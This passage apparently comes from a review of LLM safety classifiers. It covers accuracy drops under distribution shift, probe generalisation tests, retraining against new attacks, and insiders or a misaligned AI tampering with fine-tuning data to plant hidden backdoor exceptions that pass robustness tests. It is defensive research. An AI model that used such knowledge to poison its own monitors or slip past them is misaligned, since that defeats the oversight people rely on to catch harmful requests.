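A classifier can also fail without an adaptive attacker if the messages it receives differ from its training data. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available safeguard classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a request in a professional setting, such as a corporate security test or a research project. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

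These figures exaggerate the problem for some models because harmless chats make up about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that flagged nothing would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Young also gives each model's accuracy on the harmful prompts from both sets combined, which is enough to estimate how many it caught in each set. The estimates below are ranges because Young doesn't say how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model correctly left unflagged.

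| Model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts, but Llama Guard's apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mixture of prompts, as it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. In 11.1% of its responses, Granite answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it.

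Young suggests that some models may have seen the public prompts during training, but says this can't be proven. The new prompts were written for the study in styles expected to succeed, and accuracy on them has a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one prompt labeled adversarial, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database, which an honest employee might also ask.

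Fomin's experiment avoids the problem of prompts written for the study by using about 105,000 examples from 18 existing datasets of attacks and ordinary text. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of language models and first tested them the usual way, by mixing all the datasets, training on four fifths of the examples and testing on the rest. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the probe ranked a harmless example above a harmful one in about 9% of pairs instead of 0.4%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

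The probes also raised more false alarms on unfamiliar text. The Llama probe flagged 0.8% of emails from a company archive when it had been trained on other emails from that archive, and 17.4% when it hadn't. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. An operator who sets a threshold to flag 1% of harmless exam questions therefore can't assume it will flag 1% of harmless emails.

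One likely reason is that the probes learned to recognize each example's source. Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless examples, so knowing the source was enough to know the label. A separate probe could identify the source from the activations 89% of the time. Applying injection templates at equal rates to both classes avoids this shortcut. But the drop was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes, so balancing the templates would probably not be enough to make a classifier work on unfamiliar injections.

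Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving some datasets more weight and removing the parts of the activations that best revealed the source. These remedies changed accuracy on the omitted datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, far too little to close the gap.

Probes are simpler than fine-tuned classifiers, so the drop may not be the same size in fine-tuned classifiers. The same kind of test would still be useful for injected examples. A developer could collect templates from several language models and human writers, leave out one source during training, and test on that source. Testing every source this way would take a separate training run for each. Fomin also warns that a classifier that does well on such a test may still fail against an adaptive attacker.

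### Retraining as attacks change

Developers can respond to new attacks by writing new templates and retraining the classifier. ZJU-Safety's *DARWIN-Guard* automates part of this with an attack generator that supplies new adversarial data during training. According to its model card, classifiers trained on fixed datasets can fall behind as attacks change. ZJU-Safety started from Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the same classifier that did badly on Young's new prompts.

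Writing templates with a language model takes little effort, and retraining a small classifier with LoRA takes fairly little compute. Most of the work is probably in the checks after each round. The developer has to confirm that the labels are still correct and the rates still match, set the threshold again, count false alarms, and rerun old attacks to check that the classifier still catches them. More attack data can also make the training set worse, as Sharma and colleagues found with their attack generator.

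Retraining only covers attacks that the developer knows about. Successful injections are the most useful examples to add, but they are the hardest to collect because they look like ordinary harmless traffic, while failed ones are flagged and can be studied. An attack generator can find some successful injections in advance, but only those that its model can produce. Each update also comes after a delay, and attackers can start testing the new version as soon as it is running.

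Regular retraining may still be worthwhile. It could stop a published attack from working within days, or force attackers to make so many attempts that the operator notices and closes their accounts. Bowers and colleagues did not measure the effect of repeated retraining.

Each update also adds new data to the training set. Much of it may come from language models, and there may be too much for anyone to read in full, which gives an insider another opportunity to tamper with it.

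### Checking the training data separately

Bowers and colleagues found that a tampered classifier can keep a hidden exception while passing robustness tests, and that correctly labeled examples that contain injections can make the damage harder to notice. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean, contrasting data can strengthen a hidden backdoor, at least in the small models they tested.

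A developer can't treat good robustness results as evidence that the training data are intact, because those results measure the classifier's verdicts under attack, not whether the training set contains only what the developers meant to include. An unexplained loss of robustness is still a good reason to inspect the data.

Because injected examples can hide such a loss, a developer could also train a second copy of the classifier without those examples. If this copy were clearly less robust than one trained the same way on an older, trusted dataset, the new data would need closer inspection. None of these studies tried this comparison, and it would help only against tampering that reduces robustness.

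The only safeguard Bowers and colleagues recommend is that AI companies restrict internal access to the classifier's fine-tuning data. They did not test how well this works. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could change the data, but some people will always need access, and a new restriction does not reveal earlier changes. They also consider a misaligned AI a possible attacker, so the restriction should probably cover AI agents that write or edit training examples. Restricting access to the fine-tuning data does not protect the code around the classifier or the data used to pretrain its base model.

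The paper mentions three other safeguards but leaves all of them to future work. The first is an automated review of every training example. A person would need 275 hours to review 33,000 examples at 30 seconds each, so a company would probably use software for the first pass and have people check the suspicious cases. Reviewing only a random sample takes less time but can miss altered examples by chance.

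If the developer records the original query behind each injected example, a simple program can confirm that adding the template did not change the label. The original labels still need separate review. A language model could do this, but it should see the queries without their templates, because injections might mislead it just as they mislead a safeguard classifier.

Clarke and colleagues point out that an example's effect can depend on the rest of the training set, so a reviewer who checks every example one at a time may still miss it. They suggest removing or standardizing features that reveal a dataset's source before mixing it with others, but they have not tested this. The method would be awkward to apply to injection templates, which are supposed to vary.

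Another option is to keep the dataset under version control, which records every change and who made it, and to have a person or a program review changes before they take effect. This works best when changes are small. If a developer regenerates the whole dataset, nearly every line changes, and a reviewer is unlikely to notice one that shouldn't be there. It would be easier to review changes to the constitution, generation prompts and templates, and then store a fixed copy of the resulting data. Before training, a program could check that the file still matches the stored copy. This would catch later edits but not mistakes or tampering already in that copy.

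The last option is to search the finished classifier automatically for hidden exceptions. Bowers and colleagues suggest that a language model could repeatedly guess the trigger, guided by the classifier's probabilities. Any text that sharply lowers the scores of many harmful requests would need investigation, whether somebody planted the exception or the classifier is vulnerable to an ordinary injection. The search is much like an adaptive attack, except that the defender runs it and can see the exact scores. Like the robustness tests, it can find problems but can't prove that there are none.
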